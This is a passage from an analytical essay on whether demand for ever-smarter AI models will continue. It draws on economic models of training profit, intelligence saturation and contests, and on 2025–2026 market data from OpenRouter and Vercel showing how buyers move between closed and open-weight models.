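A developer has to decide whether to train the better model in the first place. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, analyse this decision for a company that trains a model and sells its output by the token. A model of quality q sells only to buyers whose reservation quality r is no higher than q. Hao and Merrill assume that reservation qualities follow a power law, with a density of buyers at r of 1/r^(1+γ). The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly buyers thin out as quality rises. Adding up all the buyers between r = 1 and r = q gives

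f(q) = (1/γ)(1 − q^(−γ)),

which becomes ln q when γ = 0. The highest price the company can charge for a token is proportional to f(q). (Hao and Merrill's condition is that γ lies above −1, with −1 itself as the limiting case. Their introduction misprints this as below −1. The formula also requires the sum to start at 1, as in their appendix, and not at 0, as in their main text.)

Suppose quality doubles from 10 to 20. How much demand grows depends almost entirely on γ:

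| γ | f(10) | f(20) | Ceiling on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | none |
| −1 | 9 | 19 | none |

Demand, f, has a ceiling only if γ is above 0, and that ceiling is 1/γ. At γ = 1, a model of quality 10 satisfies 90% of all potential buyers, which fits the claim that AI can be good enough for most buyers. At γ = 0, demand grows without limit as quality improves, but ever more slowly. At γ = −1, each additional unit of quality attracts as many buyers as the last.

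Quality is expensive, however. In Hao and Merrill's theory it depends on the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d, and whichever is scarcer limits it. With the exponent of about 0.3 that they use, doubling quality takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, and so a hundred times the computing. The company's profit is

π = t(ωf(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt)/E.

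Here t is the number of tokens it sells, and the first bracket is the price per token. The price rises with quality, at a rate ω, and falls as the company tries to sell more, at a rate δ. Training takes about 6nd arithmetical operations, producing the tokens takes 2nt, and a dollar buys E operations. If the company chooses the most profitable number of tokens to sell, this becomes

π = (1/4δ)(ωf(q) − 2n/E)² − 6nd/E.

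The square is there because a better model sells more tokens at a higher price. If we ignore the cost of producing tokens, doubling quality from 10 to 20 multiplies profit before training costs by about 4.5 at γ = −1, 1.7 at γ = 0 and 1.1 at γ = 1. The training bill goes up a hundredfold in each case. Doubling quality therefore pays off if profit before training costs was already about 30 times the old training bill at γ = −1, about 145 times at γ = 0 and almost 900 times at γ = 1.

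Cheaper computing makes the next step more affordable. Hao and Merrill prove that as long as the company can get all the data it wants (the compute-bound case), its best training budget grows no faster than E to the power (1 − αγ)/(1 + αγ), where E is the amount of computing a dollar buys and α is the exponent of 0.3. The power is 1.86 at γ = −1 and 0.54 at γ = 1. At γ = 0 it is 1, so if a dollar buys twice as much computing, the company should at most double its training budget.

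If the company has used up all the available data (the data-bound case), cheaper computing has the opposite effect. A bigger model is no use without more data, so the amount of data D determines the best model size, and cheaper hardware only reduces the bill. The best budget is roughly proportional to D²/E. This follows from assuming that the scarcer ingredient limits quality. In practice, a bigger model probably helps a little even with the same data, and developers can also generate new data.

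### What current spending implies

Hao and Merrill compare their theory with Epoch AI's published estimates as of May 2026. The computing power used to train frontier models was growing fivefold a year, the computing power a dollar buys was growing 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of training methods was growing threefold. At γ = 0, the theory's upper bound on growth in training compute is 4.11-fold a year, below the estimated fivefold. They calculate that current growth would maximize profit only if γ were about −0.77, which would mean that demand hardly tails off as models improve.

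This number is inferred from what developers spend, not measured from demand. It describes what buyers would have to be like for that spending to make sense. If developers are wrong about their buyers, or hope for something other than profit, it may not describe real buyers.

The comparison also seems to mix units, because the bound is in dollars while the fivefold growth is in computing. In dollars, training budgets grow by about 5/1.37, or 3.65-fold a year, which is within the bound for γ = 0. Putting 3.65 into Hao and Merrill's equation moves the break-even value from −0.77 to about −0.62.

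The bound is very loose, however, so γ = 0 is not enough to justify today's spending. If we maximise the profit formula directly at γ = 0, again without the cost of producing tokens, the best training budget is proportional to ln q, which grows far more slowly than 3.65-fold a year. But Hao and Merrill keep ω constant, which assumes that the market for a given quality of AI never grows. The best budget at γ = 0 is also proportional to ω², so if ω almost doubled every year as more people took up AI, spending could sensibly grow at its present rate. We can't tell from the spending data whether buyers want ever better models or there are simply more buyers each year.

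### Competition

Hao and Merrill assume that the company has a monopoly, which no AI developer does. Suppose the leader sells a model of quality 20 and a rival sells one of quality 10 for little more than it costs to run. Anyone whose reservation quality is below 10 can go to the rival, so the leader can charge a premium only to buyers with a reservation quality between 10 and 20. Those buyers make up about half of the leader's potential market at γ = −1, just under a quarter at γ = 0 and only 5% at γ = 1. Competition therefore reduces the profits from better models most when a weaker model is already good enough for most buyers.

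Fin, for example, could train an open-weight model for its own purpose instead of paying for Claude once such models came close to the frontier.

However, competition doesn't necessarily reduce spending on training. A developer that falls behind loses its premium altogether, so to keep its customers it may train a model that a monopolist wouldn't. This probably explains some of today's spending. If so, demand for better models is weaker than −0.77 suggests.

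### Will cheap models catch up?

How long the leading developer can charge a premium depends on how quickly cheap models improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that cheap models will end up almost as good as the best, even if the richest developers keep increasing their budgets exponentially.

Their estimates of progress in hardware and training methods are close to the ones Hao and Merrill use. Together, the two kinds of progress cut the cost of training a model to a given level almost fourfold a year. The price of running a model of a given level falls even faster, at least ninefold a year. Meanwhile, spending on frontier training grows about 3.6-fold a year. (The fivefold growth that Raffel gives for the cost of training matches these estimates for computing rather than for money. At 3.6-fold, two more years would multiply the bill by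 13 instead of 25.)

Gundlach and colleagues measure quality by loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss can't fall below a certain floor, because text is never completely predictable. The part above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better methods. They imagine a small developer that spends $1,000 on training a model every year and a leader that starts with the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold a year. Because costs fall for both, the small developer's effective computing grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

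The leader's enormous budget puts it ahead at first, but it soon has little loss above the floor left to remove, while the small developer's keeps shrinking by about 19% a year. The gap peaks after a little over three years, at 24% of the loss above the floor that both started with, then falls to 10% after ten years and about 1% after twenty.

A small difference in loss can still matter a lot to users. When Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into exam scores and require several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer, for the same reason that small gains matter on long tasks. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had largely caught up with the best models at any price by 2025, but scores on any test capped at 100% tend to converge. When they compare models by size instead of price, the data are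 inconclusive.

The theory also depends on a fixed training objective, the counterpart of Majumdar's fixed set of tasks. Both developers' models learn to predict the same human text, so they approach the same minimum error, and the model nearer to it has less left to gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, removes this common target. The leading developer can use its extra computing power on harder problems that nobody has written down, and its model may learn things that a model trained on human text never would. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether models would converge in that case, and they make an exception for contests, where a slight edge can decide who wins.

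Developers already train thinking models with reinforcement learning. When Sinha and colleagues compared such models on their running-total task, the best completed five times as many steps as the runner-up.

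## Are there uses for which no level of intelligence is enough?

Majumdar's limit applies only while the tasks stay the same. According to two broader arguments, the value of intelligence would be capped even if people kept finding new work for AI. One, from economics, is that intelligence achieves little without physical things to apply it to. The other is that intelligence has an upper bound and clever humans are already fairly near it.

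### Intelligence and physical work

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers whatever a person could do remotely. For example, a meal takes a cook and a recipe. AI might improve the recipe, but they know of no recipe that makes food dramatically more enjoyable, and somebody still has to cook the meal. More intelligence reduces waste, but once little waste is left, further intelligence achieves almost nothing, an effect they call intelligence saturation.

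They express it with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is total output, P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input and τ (tau) is the weight on the physical input. ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, so each adds little to output without the other. In that case, when P stays fixed and I grows without limit, I^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches τ^(1/ρ)P.

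With equal weights, ρ = −1 and P = 1, the formula becomes Y = 2/(1 + 1/I). Output is 1 at I = 1, 1.82 at I = 10 and 1.98 at I = 100, and never goes above 2. The first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 82% to output and the second adds 9%.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on ρ. Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of it, so they borrowed a value of about −2/3 from research on how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. They chose τ = 0.2 as an illustration. They also tried other values, including ρ = −0.1, which makes a large difference:

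| Intelligence input I | Output at τ = 0.5, ρ = −1 | Output at τ = 0.2, ρ = −2/3 | Output at τ = 0.2, ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 163 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 11.2 | 9.8 million |

The last column has a ceiling, but it is so high that it would hardly affect anyone's plans. If ρ is above 0, there is no ceiling. The formula makes the idea precise, but we can't use it to determine whether the economy is near saturation without a measured ρ.

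Also, the I in the formula is the amount of intelligent work, not how smart any one model is. Kording and Marinescu treat it as growing with computing power, adjusted for better methods, so a thousand copies of an old model might raise it as much as one much better model. If I saturates, demand levels off for all AI, including cheap models. This differs from a forecast in which buyers keep using more AI but stop caring how smart it is.

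The most obvious objection is that smarter AI could speed up robotics and so raise P, the physical input. Kording and Marinescu reply that robots improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. But past prices are a poor guide if the main thing robots lack is the intelligence to control them. Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people in much physical work. In that case, they would keep the same formula but divide work instead into what machines can do and what only humans can do or are allowed to do. The ceiling is proportional to P, however, so any AI that doubles P also doubles the ceiling.

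Kording and Marinescu's evidence from human intelligence is weaker than their theory. They cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140 and found that they did reasonably well but did not all become outstanding. He had also tested two future Nobel laureates and rejected them because their scores were too low. These results concern differences between people, which are small compared with the range of AI models. Kording and Marinescu also cite a finding that research productivity falls by 8–10% a year as the number of researchers grows. They take this as a sign of diminishing returns to intelligence, but it could equally mean that the remaining problems are harder, which would be a reason to want smarter researchers.

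### Chollet's bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of reasoning, made the other argument in a series of posts in March 2026. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The ratio comes from his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks.

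Efficiency has a maximum. Someone who has seen only ten tosses of a coin can't know exactly how biased it is, however clever they are. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. He doesn't say that humans have reached that maximum. He accepts that machines will be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

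Towell agrees that there is a bound but argues that humans are near it only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. He relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method is best on all possible problems. The theorem helps his argument less than it seems to, because it includes problems with no pattern at all, and the real world is more orderly. Protein folding is a better example. A protein's shape depends on how many parts affect one another at once, while a person can keep only about seven things in mind. Writing facts down doesn't remove this limit, because a person still has to think about them a few at a time. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict shapes that biologists had struggled with for decades.

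Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is the kind of tool he has in mind. But if so, we can infer little about demand for AI from his bound, since buyers pay for results and don't mind whether these come from intelligence in his sense or from speed and memory. If a model learned no more efficiently than a good scientist but could read everything in the field and work for a month without losing track, plenty of laboratories would upgrade to it. Raw capability could keep rising, and remain worth paying for, long after models reached his bound.

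### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that people should study the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists study the returns to labour, land and capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a very intelligent system may be held up by the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, human rules and habits, or the laws of physics.

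Unpredictability is the easiest of these to put into numbers. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, starting with measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days (2^10 is 1,024), and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about twenty. Intelligence has steeply diminishing returns for a task like this.

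Unlike Kording and Marinescu, Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of the other obstacles eventually. For instance, it could devise laboratory methods to replace slow animal experiments, or help physicists build a bigger particle accelerator. His best example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He infers that the delay was due to a lack of ingenuity, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One delayed discovery isn't enough to establish that figure, and Amodei has a financial interest in the claim because his company would sell the AI that provides the extra talent. But the example strongly suggests that a shortage of laboratories isn't yet the only thing holding biology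 back.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote to the essay. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly but other factors to limit its effects. If he is right, a laboratory might have no use for a smarter model this year but find one very useful in five years, once it has the equipment to run that model's experiments.

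### When an opponent can upgrade too

In a contest, how much intelligence is enough depends on the opponent. If one of two equal chess players gains 400 Elo points, that player will win nearly every game until the other gains 400 too. They are then level again, though both play far better than before, and neither could have safely stopped at the old level. Financial trading is similar, since a good forecast of a share price earns money only until other traders have acted on it.

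A model devised by the economist Gordon Tullock gives an idea of how much rivals would spend. Two of them compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. One that spends x against a rival's y expects to gain

Vx/(x + y) − x.

If each firm chooses its best response to the other, each spends V/4, a quarter of the prize, however capable their models already are. So no level of intelligence ends the spending. But the size of the prize does limit it, since a firm won't pay $10 million for a better model to win a $1 million contract.

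Computer security is the contest with the clearest recent evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the larger versions remain impractical to break.

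*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer's assessment, points out that the attack on HAWK contains no fundamentally new mathematics and applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This fits Chollet's view that machines gain mainly from speed and memory. HAWK's designers needed to know about the weakness whether finding it took genius or patience. They could restore the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency had been its main attraction.

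In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The old cryptography always had these weaknesses and was good enough only as long as nobody could find them. Since two companies found them separately, others probably can too.

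Unlike a chess player, a defender may be able to win for good. If a cipher has no practical attack, a smarter attacker gains nothing. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* expresses reasonable confidence in ciphers such as AES, which scramble data so thoroughly that extra intelligence may not help much. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, is less certain because it depends on a handful of mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, but that too few people have studied for anyone to be sure. Until that changes, whoever designs or approves these systems has a reason to test them with the best model available, because an attacker may have one just as good.

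Contests are also more common than this example might suggest. Appealing Azhar's parking ticket doesn't take a Nobel laureate's intelligence, but it might if the council used a frontier model to oppose appeals. Lawsuits, advertising, negotiations and job applications all involve rivals. In many of them, though, a human judge or customer decides the outcome, and may not be able to tell an excellent argument from a slightly better one.

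### Problems beyond the experts

Research mathematics needs hardly any physical input, so Kording and Marinescu's ceiling should have little effect there. It also can't run out of problems, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program, however clever, can answer every mathematical question of a certain kind. The practical question is whether models are still improving on problems that most experts struggle with.

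In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch declared the test saturated.

Two months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians widely regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude had already raised the share of zeros proved to satisfy the hypothesis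 from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

Computer checking matters because human checking can become the next limit on progress. Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. Even when Lean checks a proof, an expert has to make sure that it proves the intended statement. In fields where nobody can check results easily, smarter models may produce more discoveries than people can use.

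Harder problems remain. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty, and let five models spend up to $300 on each. GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The gains on Tier 4 have ended, as Majumdar's theorem implies they must, but nearly all the gains on this harder set are still to come.

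Spending more on a weaker model doesn't seem to make up the difference. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours on ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A harness called ProofCouncil, built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888, so the two additional solutions cost more than $900 each. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors on every problem. Ten problems are a small sample, but someone who needed these proofs in October could not have used the open-weight system instead.

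None of this rules out a ceiling further up. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, written by a cryptographer, says, "If there's a ceiling out there, I don't yet see evidence of it." The cryptographer finds that models are helpful up to a certain point in advanced research and then suddenly clueless, and that this point keeps moving outwards. If some level of intelligence is enough for this kind of work, it would have to be beyond that point.

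### Who would pay for the next model?

Results like these are better evidence of what models can do than of what customers will pay for. Anthropic itself paid for the HAWK attack, and nobody was waiting to buy a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Demanding uses will keep developers training better models only if customers value those uses enough to cover the cost.

Uses like these can make up a large share of spending even if they are a small share of requests. The HAWK attack, for example, cost about as much as Fin originally charged for 100,000 resolved customer-service conversations. Their share of spending is hard to measure, partly because a bank's security team and its marketing department may use the same coding tool. The number of direct buyers also understates how many people benefit, because everyone who banks online needs sound cryptography but only a few organisations have to test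 it.

OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training, according to leaked documents that Raffel cites. A thousand organisations could cover that by each contributing $10 million a year, on top of the cost of running the model. Large banks, drug companies, chip designers and governments could plausibly afford this. But if the training bill grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, each organisation would have to contribute $130 million a year after two years. After five years the total bill would be about $6 trillion a year, roughly twice what the whole world now spends on research and development.

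A few very valuable uses could therefore pay for several more generations of models at the present rate of growth, but not indefinitely. Progress would continue after that growth stopped. By the same estimates, cheaper hardware and better methods would still give a developer with a constant budget almost four times as much effective computing each year, provided somebody kept paying for the research behind them. Most users could then keep getting better models, even though they didn't need them.

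## Do buyers still move to smarter models?

When customers can easily switch models, their choices give some idea of what a better model is worth to them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied such customers on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. They collected each model's daily prices and token counts for 2025 from OpenRouter's website. For Azure, they had figures on how much individual firms used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. They measured model quality with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks and runs from 0 to 1.

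OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and they use nearly half of their tokens for programming. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that has settled on one frontier model has little reason to use a marketplace, so OpenRouter's data probably understate demand for the best models and overstate how readily buyers switch. Azure has more large, established firms as customers, but the only widely used models it offered in those years were OpenAI's.

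### Below the frontier but moving up

In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but half of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored 0.44 or less, and only a tenth went to models above about 0.6. Customers used smarter models for programming (an average score of 0.51) and science (0.47) than for trivia (0.37) and translation (0.32). They also used weaker models for role-play.

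Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the extra intelligence of frontier models doesn't justify their higher price. But the prices people paid are a poor guide to how much intelligence a job needs. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Legal work is unlikely to need less intelligence than improving a web page's search ranking.

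These figures suggest that models were already smarter than much of the market needed. But customers were still moving to smarter models, and the median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. They kept paying roughly $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, while the price of any given level of intelligence fell sharply. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

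Suppose a customer starts the year with a model that scores 0.30 and costs $1, while the best model scores 0.50 and costs $10. By December, a 0.30 model costs 10 cents, a 0.44 model costs $1, and the best model scores 0.70 and still costs $10. If the customer moves to the 0.44 model, it uses the whole price cut to get a better model instead of saving 90 cents, and its new model is still far below the best one.

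Buyers did give up some of the saving, though the true figure is harder to work out. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra hundredth on the index went with a price about 3.9% higher, so a model scoring 0.14 higher cost roughly 70% more on the same day. In a 2026 version of the study for the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis emphasize the rise more. They write that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", in a passage that asator quotes at length in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

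When Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older model immediately fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. Customers evidently prefer a better model at the same price, but they may not be willing to pay extra for one. They did pass up open-weight models that had similar scores on the index and cost almost 90% less. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss some of what closed models do better, or that buyers may worry about privacy and customer support.

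The median could also have risen because new customers brought harder work, even if nobody upgraded. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because new customers wouldn't make the old model's traffic drop within days, as it did after the Claude launches. Launches of cheap models looked different. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, total use grew and no rival lost much. It seems to have attracted work that nobody had given to a model before.

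Few firms were yet dividing their work between cheap and expensive models, which Siegler expects them to do. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest used one model for over 90% of their tokens.

### Agents and open-weight models in 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026, 25 times as many as in the year before. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week and 78% in the week of 23 November. Most of that usage went to Chinese models, according to *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026).

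This share has risen and fallen before. Demirer and colleagues report that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December after the American company xAI released a cheap closed model for programming. The later rise is much larger and coincides with the spread of agents, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens went from 19% to 79%. OpenRouter says that in early 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year.

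The average price per token, which had been flat, fell by 84% between early January and late November. A shift to worse models could lower the average, but so could the use of agents. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so in October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that looked human. Providers cache the repeated text and charge about an eighth of the usual input price for it. A customer who went from no cached text to 90% cached text would therefore see its average input price fall by 79% without changing models.

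Zhang lists better caching among the causes of the price fall. OpenRouter's figures fit this explanation. Between January and November, the price for human-like use only halved, from 82 to 41 cents per million tokens, while the price for agents dropped from $1.00 to 12 cents. Demirer and colleagues couldn't see cached tokens and left out the caching discount, so their flat prices for 2025 aren't comparable with OpenRouter's falling prices for 2026. Buyers may have stopped moving to smarter models, but the 84% figure is weak evidence of that.

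The scores of the models people used are better evidence. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, matched OpenRouter's most popular models to the Artificial Analysis index for 30 weeks from November 2025. About 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below that week's best. The share going to models within 10% of the best fell from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. In the week of 10 August 2026, six models accounted for 80% of the volume. Their average score was 77% of the best available, and they cost a fortieth as much as Anthropic's Fable 5.

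Tunguz concludes that cheaper models are already good enough and that each new frontier model should win over fewer customers than the last. But he also reports in the same post that the best models' scores had risen by two-thirds since November. A model at 77% of the new frontier scores about 28% above the old one (0.77 × 1.67 = 1.28), so by this index the typical token on OpenRouter in August came from a better model than anyone could have bought nine months earlier. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating the index as a linear scale, and a 28% higher score need not mean a model is 28% more useful. Even so, these buyers were still moving to better models, at low prices.

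### Shares of tokens and shares of money

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway to many developers' models and publishes monthly figures. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, the first of these reports, drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The later reports give the share of open-weight models in both tokens and spending:

| Month (2026) | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
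|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports the August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* and calculates from them that a closed model's token cost 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. By October, the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). OpenRouter found a similar division of spending in November, when closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money even though open-weight models handled more than 70% of its tokens.

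Anthropic benefits most from this. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens. In programming, the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Vercel's explanation is that cheap models can't do what Anthropic's customers need. Technical lock-in is an unlikely alternative explanation because switching is easy, but habit and caution could still keep some customers paying more than they have to.

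Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate. Its July figures for open-weight models also cover only four Chinese developers that serve their own models. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the contrast between tokens and money.

Token counts are a better guide than spending to how much work a cheap model can do, although agents that repeatedly reread the same files inflate the count. Spending matters more to whether developers will keep training frontier models. A falling share can also hide rapid growth. On OpenRouter, closed models' share fell from 69% of 5.4 trillion weekly tokens to 22% of 250 trillion over the year, but the number of tokens they processed each week grew about 15-fold. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between January and November. Even if closed models had received all spending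 in January, spending on them must have grown at least about sixfold.

This growth may be slowing. OpenRouter reports that weekly spending has lagged behind token use since early October 2026 and suggests that businesses are starting to watch their AI bills more closely.

Many customers who pay for closed models also evidently choose one just below the best. Tunguz cites figures from the financial software company Ramp showing that Anthropic's top model, Fable 5, accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its revenue from Ramp's customers a month after launch. Fable 5 did better on Vercel, with 13% of all spending in July, but still came second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

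Buyers of open-weight models have started paying more for quality too. Nearly all the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July came from two new models for long agent tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Customers who pay for closed models are partly paying to get capabilities early. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models lag by about four months on Epoch AI's index, and by 4.4 months in Mozilla's own analysis of METR's time horizons. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla promotes open-source software and has an interest in finding a small gap, but Epoch's estimate is almost the same.

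Open-weight models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. One reason to doubt this is that the best closed model's lead on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But Tunguz finds the gap closing on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best open-weight model averaged 47.5% of the top score around the start of 2026 and 70.9% that spring. Both could be right, because Arena voters judge short answers, while the index gives more weight to difficult problems.

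The high spending on closed models is more striking given a four-month lag, because buyers who could wait that long would pay far less for the same capability. Some can't wait because they would fall behind their competitors, and a programmer whose work is still too hard for the cheap models would lose four months of help. But part of the premium must also pay for things besides intelligence, such as support, reliability and an American supplier.

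### How quickly do customers switch?

*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's data that models on the company's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks, and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Earlier in the year, in July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had joined the gateway within the previous six months. Frontier models hold the lead for only 41 days on average, according to *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026).

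If most buyers had all the intelligence they wanted, they would have less reason to test new models so often, but the new models they move to aren't always smarter. DeepSeek went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July, mostly through V4 Flash, its cheapest model. When OpenAI's volume grew in July, 85% of the increase came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. The half-life measures how fast buyers switch models, whether they switch to smarter models or weaker ones.

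The average price per token on Vercel fell 13.6% in July. It fell another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Vercel calculates that July's average would hardly have changed if customers had kept June's mix of models. So the July fall came from customers moving work to cheaper models, or bringing new work to them, rather than from price cuts.

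Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, a quarter cut their cost per token by over 30% and another quarter increased it by at least 20%. The median team's cost fell by only 2.9%. Costs generally fell for teams that had been paying a lot and rose for teams that had been paying little. Vercel sees this as the two ends of the market converging, but some of it is probably chance. A team that happens to run an unusually expensive job in June will tend to look cheaper in July even if it hasn't decided to spend less.

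The fastest-adopted model in the history of Vercel's AI Gateway is a narrow one. TypeSafe AI's Jev returns decisions with confidence scores and can't write text (Constantin, 2026, *TypeSafe Jev*). On its first day in September 2026, it reached more than twice the share of teams that any other recent launch did, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. By mid-November, 19% of teams were using it, compared with 9.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Vercel, 2026, *AI model leaderboards*). Teams can easily try a model without relying on it, so these figures don't measure how much work each team gave Jev. But many teams apparently had jobs that don't require a model that can write, such as sorting messages or approving transactions.

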